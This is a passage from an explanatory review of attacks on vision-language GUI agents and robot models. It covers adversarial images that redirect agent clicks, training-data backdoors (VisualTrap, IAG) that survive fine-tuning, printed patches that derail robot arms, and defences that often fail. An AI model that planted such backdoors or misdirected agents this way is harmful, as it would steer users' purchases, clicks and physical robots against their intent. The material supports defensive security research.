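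The results may not apply to current commercial agents either. The six VLMs are open models from several generations back, and the altered pictures succeeded 81% to 94% of the time on close relatives of the original model but only 5% to 24% of the time on models with a different design. However, *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?* (2026) placed harmless-looking icons on screenshots and disrupted 19 models without access to their internals.

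Han and colleagues also left out agents that write click coordinates. Ran and Zhao attacked two such models, using the models' weights and altering the whole screenshot. They moved the click to an element they had chosen in 44.9% of cases on one model and 62.7% on the other, compared with 13% and 16% for the best earlier method. In one example, a click meant for the quantity field landed on the checkout button.

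Ran and Zhao's attack must also account for how the model's output becomes a click, since the model writes the click's coordinates as digits. Suppose the attacker wants the first digit to be 5, and the altered image leads the model to assign probabilities of 0.48 to 1, 0.16 to 8 and 0.36 to 9. The average digit is exactly 5, but the model writes 1 because it is the most likely. Ran and Zhao therefore raise the probability of each wanted digit directly, and give most weight to the digits that move the click furthest. When any wrong location counted as a success, their success rates were 75.1% and 72.9%, but these figures also include unreadable answers that produced no click.

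### Three defences and some cruder ones

The table gives results for defences against WebMirage. Accuracy without an attack starts at 100% because the team kept only tasks that the agents could complete.

| Defence | Attack success (%) | Accuracy without an attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9 | 100.0 |
| WebSentinel | 86.5 | 98.6 |
| Consistency Check | 90.5 | 92.5 |
| WebGuard | 91.9 | 100.0 |
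| JPEG compression | 75.2 | 89.3 |
| Blur | 82.5 | 100.0 |
| Strong random noise | 45.7 | 58.5 |

WebSentinel, Consistency Check and WebGuard were built for other attacks. WebSentinel searches the page's text for injected commands, but WebMirage adds none. WebGuard judges whether a proposed action is risky, but clicking a product is normal on a shopping page. Consistency Check writes its own captions for the page's images and compares them with the agent's interpretation. It probably fails because the picture of the seller's kettle still shows a kettle, so the caption matches the agent's interpretation.

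The team also tried replacing labels such as A with random strings that changed at every step. On shopping tasks, this cut the attack's success rate from 93.8% to 11.7%, but it also cut accuracy without an attack to 15.9%. The models could hardly use the random labels, so the result is weak evidence that such labels would protect a working agent. Training models to use them might restore accuracy, but nobody knows whether the protection would remain.

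### Backdoors planted during training

An attacker can also tamper with the model instead of the picture. In *VisualTrap*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor in the training that teaches a VLM to locate screen elements. Each training example had a screenshot, a description of an element and the element's correct position. In some examples, they added a small patch of noise at a random place in the screenshot and replaced the correct position with the patch's position, leaving the description unchanged. The model learned to point at the patch regardless of the description.

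VisualTrap can only send clicks to where the attacker has placed a patch. *IAG* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lets the attacker name any object in the image. A second network turns the attacker's description, such as "the subscribe button", into a faint pattern and adds it to the whole image. The researchers trained this network together with the VLM, so that the VLM learned to locate the object encoded in the pattern instead of the one the user requested.

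| | VisualTrap | IAG |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Small patch of noise at the place to click | Faint pattern over the whole image, made for the named object |
| Poisoned share of training examples | 10%, with nearly 90% success at 5% | 5%, with slightly lower success at 1% |
| Success in misdirecting the model | 94.1% and 94.8% on screenshots, for two model sizes | 25.7% to 34.7% on web pages, 35.3% to 68.1% on photographs |
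| Accuracy on clean screenshots, with and without the backdoor | 71.6% and 71.0% (smaller model), 78.7% and 79.0% (larger) | 61.0% and 63.7%, 75.7% and 76.7%, 77.7% and 79.0% (three models) |
| Effect of further training on clean data | Little, if the image encoder is poisoned | Success falls by 3 to 4 points on photographs |

IAG's lower success rates are unsurprising, since the model has to recover the meaning of a hidden description, often of an object it was never trained to find. A web page may also contain hundreds of possible targets. On photographs, an earlier method, Imperio, did nearly as well as IAG in several tests and slightly better in one. IAG's advantage is clearer on web pages, where it succeeded in 32.3% of cases against one model, compared with 16.0% for Imperio.

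Both backdoors would be hard to notice by measuring accuracy on the task they target. But IAG reduced some other abilities. One model's score on MMBench, a general test of image understanding, fell from 82.7% to 78.4%.

The teams assume different kinds of access. Li and colleagues assume that the attacker trains the model and publishes it for others to download. VisualTrap requires only that the attacker can plant training examples, but 5% of a big dataset is a lot for an outsider to plant. Publishing a poisoned model may be easier here too, and Ye and colleagues suggest it as one possible route.

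### Whether the backdoor survives

Developers who download such a model usually train it further for their own purposes. Ye and colleagues turned their poisoned models into agents by fine-tuning them on clean examples of phone and web tasks. The trigger still worked in 73% to 91% of phone tests and 91% to 98% of web tests. In one example, an agent that should have been searching for a laptop on eBay instead clicked "Accept All" on a cookie notice that carried the trigger.

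The backdoor survived fine-tuning better when the image encoder had learned it than when the language model had. After fine-tuning, the attack's success rate in the smaller agent fell to between 9% and 53% when Ye and colleagues had poisoned only the language model, but stayed between 74% and 92% when they had poisoned only the image encoder. Training the grounding model on more clean examples, up to half the original amount, also did little against a poisoned encoder. A developer who trains only the language model would therefore leave a poisoned encoder unchanged.

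They used a light form of fine-tuning that leaves most of the model's original weights unchanged, and they acknowledge that full fine-tuning might erase the trigger. The backdoor also worked without any fine-tuning when GPT-4o planned the task and the poisoned model only located the elements, so the click could be wrong even when GPT-4o's plan was entirely correct. In this setup, the backdoor succeeded in 82% to 88% of web tests but only about 40% of desktop tests, possibly because the desktop screenshots had a much higher resolution.

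In IAG, Li and colleagues show the encoder's attention maps for one photograph, where attention shifted from the man the user asked about to the woman the attacker had named. One example is weak evidence about the mechanism. IAG's tests also stop at the location the model outputs, and VisualTrap's agent tests use recorded screenshots. Unlike WebMirage, neither study measured the whole path to a browser click.

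### The same page under each attack

On the shopping page, WebMirage lets the seller of kettle D win sales from people who want a similar kettle. The seller needs the weights of the model that the customer's agent uses but doesn't have to tamper with it, so downloading the model from a trusted source gives no protection.

With VisualTrap, the seller puts the trigger in the same photo, and a poisoned agent clicks that photo whether the user wants another kettle, the search box or the checkout button. An agent that kept doing this would soon look broken. The attack would be harder to notice on a site the attacker runs, where the trigger could be on a single button that the agent encounters once.

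IAG would let an attacker target the checkout button on one visit and a subscription offer on the next. But its pattern covers the whole image, so a seller who controls only one photo couldn't use the tested version. The attack also mostly fails on an unpoisoned model. When Li and colleagues trained only the pattern-making network and left the VLM clean, the attack succeeded on web pages 4.7% and 8.3% of the time for the two models they tried.

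### Checking the click before it happens

An agent could check the chosen element against the request before clicking. *GUI-Lens* (2026) does this to improve accuracy, by marking the proposed click on the screenshot and asking the VLM whether the mark is on the requested control. But the same VLM proposes and checks the click, so a backdoor or an altered image could affect both steps.

Liu and colleagues built a check that runs outside the agent. It crops the screenshot around the planned click and compares the crop with reference images of permitted and restricted controls. It also independently compares the agent's written reasoning with examples of safe and dangerous intentions. It blocks the click if either comparison indicates danger.

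The test used 260 screenshots of professional software, with one correct click and three simulated wrong clicks for each. The best version blocked 87.4% of the wrong clicks and allowed 88.8% of the correct ones. The resulting false-alarm rate of 11.2% is high for everyday use. If the errors were independent, a task with ten correct clicks would finish without a false alarm only about 30% of the time.

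The text comparison helps with buttons such as "Send", which look the same in harmless and harmful uses. In 20 such scenarios, the text comparison caught all the dangerous clicks and the image comparison caught none. The text comparison would help less against VisualTrap, because a planner can correctly name the checkout button in its reasoning while the grounding model points at the kettle. Liu and colleagues didn't test their check against grounding backdoors, and they say it doesn't account for attackers who design images to fool it.

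The check also needs a trustworthy screenshot. Liu and colleagues show that a compromised agent program can swap the pictures of two buttons before the VLM receives the screenshot. The model then correctly locates "Acknowledge Alert" in the altered screenshot, but the click lands on a button that resets an administrator's password. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) covers the related case where the screen changes after the agent has chosen where to click. Its defence compares the area around the click with the earlier screenshot and cancels the click if the two differ. That defence wouldn't stop WebMirage or the backdoors, because their altered images are already there when the agent takes its first screenshot.

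A more direct check would read the clicked element's name from the page's code and compare it with the request. On the shopping page, it should stop a click on a kettle when the user asked for the checkout button. If the user asked for a cheap blue kettle, it wouldn't stop WebMirage from replacing one with another, because both fit the request. If the user asked for the cheapest one, the check could compare the prices.

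## Robots whose attention moves to a printed patch

A robot's choice of object is harder to check before it acts than a click on a web page. A click targets a named element in the page's code, but a command to a robot arm specifies only how to move, not which object to grasp. Anyone who can leave a printed sheet on the table can change what the robot's camera records.

### From a camera image to a movement

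Developers make a vision-language-action (VLA) model by training a VLM further on recordings of robots, so that it produces movements instead of sentences. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenVLA, which has the same single-sequence design as LLaVA-More but combines two image encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP. OpenVLA produces the next movement as seven numbers: three for the change in the hand's position, three for its rotation and one for the gripper. Other VLA models, such as π0, use a separate network called an action expert, which produces a sequence of movements at once.

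The arm then moves, the camera takes a new picture and the model runs again:

$$a_t = f(x_t, l), \qquad s_{t+1} = T(s_t, a_t)$$

Here *x* is the image at step *t*, *l* is the instruction, *a* is the movement, and *s* is the state of the arm and the objects, which determines the next image. One wrong movement therefore changes all the later images. The arm may drift further off course, or the model may correct the error at the next step.

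All the attacks in this section were tested in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four suites of ten tasks each. Spatial varies the layout, Object varies the objects, Goal varies the task, and Long contains longer tasks. Episodes last up to 220 steps in Spatial and 520 in Long.

### Attention from action tokens

The positions at which the model works out a movement are its action tokens, which gather information from the image through attention. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning*, measure how much of this attention goes to a printed patch:

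$$\text{patch attention} = \frac{1}{|Q|\,|K|}\sum_{q\in Q}\sum_{k\in K}\bar{A}_{q,k}$$

*Q* is the set of action tokens, *K* is the set of image tokens that the patch covers, and *A* is the attention weight between them, averaged over the last three layers.

If an image is split into 256 tokens, a patch that fills 5% of it covers about 13 of them. If an action token's attention weight were all spread evenly over the image, each image token would get 0.004. If half the weight went to the patch, the patch's tokens would get 0.038 each on average, about ten times as much.

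The choice of layers may matter. *Gaze Prompts* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found that attention in π0's last layers gathers on sinks whatever the picture contains, and so measured the middle layers instead. If OpenVLA behaves similarly, a patch could look bright in the last three layers partly because it has become a new sink.

### A patch with two aims

Zhang and colleagues study a failure they call attention hijacking. To produce it, they use the model's weights to compute a printable pattern meant to draw the action tokens' attention to the patch. The pattern is also meant to disrupt visual meaning, by pushing the model's representation of the image away from the normal one and changing how well it matches the instruction. These two effects should reinforce each other, because attention determines how much the patch contributes and the patch's value vectors determine what it contributes.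 They randomly vary the patch's position, angle, size and lighting during the computation so that the pattern still works in front of a real camera.

The table gives the percentage of episodes in which OpenVLA failed.

| Suite | No patch | Random pattern | Combined patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 14.2 | 35.8 | 100 |
| Object | 11.6 | 44.6 | 100 |
| Goal | 20.8 | 42.0 | 100 |
| Long | 46.2 | 75.6 | 100 |

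The team also computed one patch only to draw attention and another only to disrupt meaning. Each raised the failure rate, and the patch combining both aims raised it most in every suite. They plot these results without giving exact figures.

However, a patch can defeat OpenVLA without targeting attention. EDPA, an earlier patch that disrupts meaning instead, also caused 100% failure in all four suites. The combined patch had an advantage on stronger models. It made OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA with better fine-tuning, fail 97.7% of the time on average, compared with 64.8% for EDPA. On π0, the combined patch caused 62.6% failure and EDPA 46.1%. Zhang and colleagues describe these results as transfer to models the patch wasn't computed on, but they also show patches computed on OpenVLA-OFT itself, so it isn't clear how much access the attacker had.

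The random pattern's effect is surprisingly large, but much of it may come from random placement, which can put a patch over the target or the gripper. When Lu and colleagues kept patches off the objects, random noise lowered OpenVLA's average success only from 76.5% to 71.7%.

### Retraining the image encoder

The defence, structure-aware robust fine-tuning (SARF), uses two copies of OpenVLA, a teacher and a student. The teacher stays fixed and receives clean images. The student receives disturbed versions of them, and training changes only its image encoder. Changing the encoder can still change the frozen language model's attention, because the image tokens' keys depend on the encoder's output.

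Training pushes the student towards the teacher in three ways. Each image patch should keep a similar vector, patches relevant to the instruction should keep the same relations to one another, and the action tokens should attend to the same places. The last goal uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the teacher's attention *P* and the student's attention *R*:

$$D_{\mathrm{JS}} = \frac12\sum_k P_k\log\frac{P_k}{M_k} + \frac12\sum_k R_k\log\frac{R_k}{M_k}, \qquad M_k=\frac{P_k+R_k}{2}$$

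The divergence is zero when the two distributions match. For example, the teacher might give 0.8 of its attention to a bowl, 0.1 to the spot where the patch lies and 0.1 to everything else. A student that gives the bowl 0.1 and the patch 0.8 has a divergence of 0.31 from the teacher. If training changes these to 0.7 and 0.2, the divergence falls to 0.01.

| Suite | No patch, with SARF | Random pattern, with SARF | Combined patch, with SARF | Combined patch, with EDPA's defence |
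|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 14.4 | 15.0 | 17.0 | 90.2 |
| Object | 11.8 | 12.4 | 14.2 | 99.8 |
| Goal | 21.0 | 22.2 | 26.5 | 97.2 |
| Long | 46.6 | 48.8 | 56.8 | 99.0 |

SARF cut the average failure rate under attack from 100% to 28.6%. When no patch was present, it raised the failure rate by only 0.3 percentage points, and it adds no computation when the robot runs. But it requires retraining and access to the model's attention, and Zhang and colleagues tested it only on OpenVLA.

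The attention goal accounts for most of the protection. Removing it from training raised the failure rate under attack in Spatial from 17.0% to 87.5%. But training on that goal alone still left a 54.4% failure rate under attack and raised the failure rate without a patch to 34.7%, so training also requires the goals that preserve the model's other visual information.

The combined-patch results for SARF come from an attacker who recomputed the patch against the defended model. But that attacker kept the same two aims, and an attacker who looked for a weakness outside the attention SARF protects might do better. Zhang and colleagues list attacks designed by other teams as future work.

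### How much aiming at attention adds

Lu and colleagues tried to make a universal patch, a single pattern that works across tasks and on models the attacker can't inspect. They computed it on OpenVLA and tested it on other models. A version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on all four suites completed 98% of simulated tasks without the patch and 6% with it; the best earlier patches reduced success to 41%. On π0, which differs more from OpenVLA in design and training, success fell only from 92% to 86%.

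Their calculation also rewarded attention to the patch, measured from the instruction's tokens instead of the action tokens. Removing this reward hardly weakened the attack. In a harder transfer test, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 61.5% of the time with the full patch and 62.5% with a patch computed without the attention reward. Its success rate rose to 85.8% when the team instead removed the part of the calculation that pushes the image's features away from normal. A patch that changes features may still draw attention, but an attacker evidently doesn't have to optimize for attention.

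Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, limited what the attacker observes. The attacker gets only the opening frames of a task, together with information from inside the model, and then places one patch that stays put. The method picks the spot that draws the most attention from the instruction. It then computes a pattern that should make the arm turn sharply and move the attention of the instruction's nouns. For each noun, the team measures how far the centre of its attention moves:

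$$d^2 = (\hat{x}-x)^2 + (\hat{y}-y)^2$$

If the centre for "bowl" moves three image patches to the right and four down, *d* is five patches.

Wang and colleagues caution that this displacement is a proxy for a change in how the model connects words to objects, not a causal explanation of its decision. The same applies to Zhang and colleagues' heatmaps, which show attention fixed on the patch throughout a failed run. The changed features could have caused both the attention and the failure.

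OpenVLA failed in an average of 81.0% of episodes with 30 opening frames and 58.7% with ten. Removing the noun term lowered the 30-frame failure rate to 64.2%, and removing the sharp turns instead lowered it to 67.0%. So targeting attention helped this attack more than it helped the universal patch. Compressing or blurring the camera images reduced failures by less than two percentage points.

By definition, these rates include episodes that would have failed anyway, and they are hard to compare with the other studies' rates. With one older patch, the failure rate on Long with ten frames was only 12.0%, far below the 46.2% that Zhang and colleagues measured there without a patch.

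### Failing on a chosen object

Like the altered instructions in VLA-Fool, these patches only make the robot fail. The patch in *One Patch, Many Policies* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also lets the attacker choose which object the robot fails to handle, by placing the patch flat beneath that object. The attacker can move the patch under another object without recomputing it.

Liu and colleagues computed the pattern on FastWAM, a world action model, which predicts how a scene will change and produces movements. They maximized the change in the action expert's internal vectors just before it outputs a movement, without targeting attention. The better of their two versions lowered average success from 93.0% to 24.3% on π0, a model they hadn't used to compute the patch. With a random pattern in the same place, success was 76.3%. Success was 50.0% when the same patch was at the centre of the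 table, and over 70% when it was in two other spots.

Six tasks tested whether the patch could disrupt the handling of one chosen object. Each task involved moving two objects, with the patch beneath the second. Across five models, the robot completed 10 of 300 episodes with one version of the patch and 7 of 300 with the other. In 87% and 90% of the failures, respectively, it still handled the first object correctly. The disruption was less confined to the second object on π0, where those figures were 63% and 69%.

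This is good evidence that the harm is partly local, since the patch was on the table while the robot handled the first object. But errors that build up over time would also affect the second object more. Reporting the same breakdown for a random pattern would help separate the two explanations.

Making a robot mishandle a chosen object is different from making it pursue the attacker's target, and none of these experiments made a robot deliver an object to a place the attacker had chosen. Some earlier attacks push the arm towards a chosen movement, but that movement may not complete the task the attacker wants. A printed command, as in *CHAI*, aims at a particular decision, and an observer can check directly whether the system made it. With a patch, a high rate of failed tasks doesn't show that the arm reached for the patch.

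### Simulated and printed patches

The table compares success rates in simulation with results on real robots.

| Attack | Success in simulation, before and after | Real robot with a printed patch |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 76.8% to 0% (OpenVLA) | 72.0% to 23.0%, with 100 trials for each of three tasks |
| Lu and colleagues | 98% to 6% (OpenVLA-OFT) | Every trial failed, in a few trials of three tasks |
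| Wang and colleagues | To 19.0% (OpenVLA, 30 frames) | 72% to 12% and 58% to 8%, with 50 trials per task |
| Liu and colleagues | 93.0% to 24.3% (π0) | The patch disrupted the robot's tasks |

Printed patches can clearly work, but the size of their effect is less certain. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues report a real-robot success rate for a meaningless pattern of the same size, so part of the drop in success may come from any large sheet being in view. Wang and colleagues also mounted their 18-centimetre patch upright, roughly facing the camera, where a person would probably notice it.

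Some results labelled "physical" come from simulation. Lu and colleagues computed their "physical" patches from recordings of real robots but tested them in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark. One such patch left OpenVLA-OFT with 40% success instead of 6%. They attribute the gap to the clutter, blur and distortion in real scenes, and add that a real robot's smoothed movements can partly compensate for bad decisions.

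On a real robot arm, SARF also raised average success under the printed patch from 23.0% to 65.0%, while EDPA's defence reached 40.7%. Zhang and colleagues don't report results for the defended arm without a patch, so it is unknown whether SARF lowers success outside simulation when no patch is present.

### Human gaze as a guide

Steering a robot's attention can also improve its work. An instruction such as "bus the table" stays the same throughout a task, but the object that matters changes from moment to moment. In Gaze Prompts, Zhou and colleagues got this information by tracking the eyes of the people who demonstrated the tasks. The eye tracker was in the virtual-reality headset they used to control a two-armed robot.

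The team drew a crosshair on each training image where the operator was looking, then fine-tuned π0 on these images. They separately trained a small network to predict the gaze location from recent images and the instruction. When the robot works alone, this network places the crosshair.

Across six real tasks, with 50 trials each, average success rose from 26.3% to 56.0%. Success at threading a toilet roll onto a spindle rose from 18% to 72%, while success at folding a towel hardly changed (42% to 44%). Another method used the same gaze data only in training, to push the model's attention towards the operator's gaze, and reached 33.3%.

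To measure the effect on attention, Zhou and colleagues kept a scene of red and yellow bowls fixed and changed which colour the robot had to stack. They compared the two maps of attention from the instruction to the image, using the same kind of divergence as in SARF. The divergence was 0.047 for ordinary π0, 0.068 with gaze used only in training and 0.117 with the crosshair. With the crosshair, success rose from 40% to 84% for red bowls and from 36% to 60% for yellow ones. The attention result is partly a consequence of the design, because the predictor also receives the instruction and can move the crosshair to the other bowls. Removing the crosshair from the trained robot's images lowered success on this task from 72% to 58%, compared with 38% for ordinary π0, so most of the gain remained.

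Marking a target's current position isn't always enough. When the robot had to catch a rolling ball, it succeeded 12% of the time with a crosshair on the ball's current position, no better than the 14% without one. Success rose to 38% with a crosshair on the ball's calculated future position and to 52% with predicted human gaze. Almost a second before the arm moved, operators' eyes had settled near where they would catch the ball, so their gaze carried information about the next action as well as the current target.

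The benefit persisted when the team added unfamiliar objects to the table, with 68% success at stacking bowls compared with 40% for ordinary π0. Zhou and colleagues didn't test adversarial patches. They acknowledge that a wrong prediction can put the crosshair in a misleading place, so a patch that caused the small predictor to make this error might misdirect the robot without attacking π0 itself.
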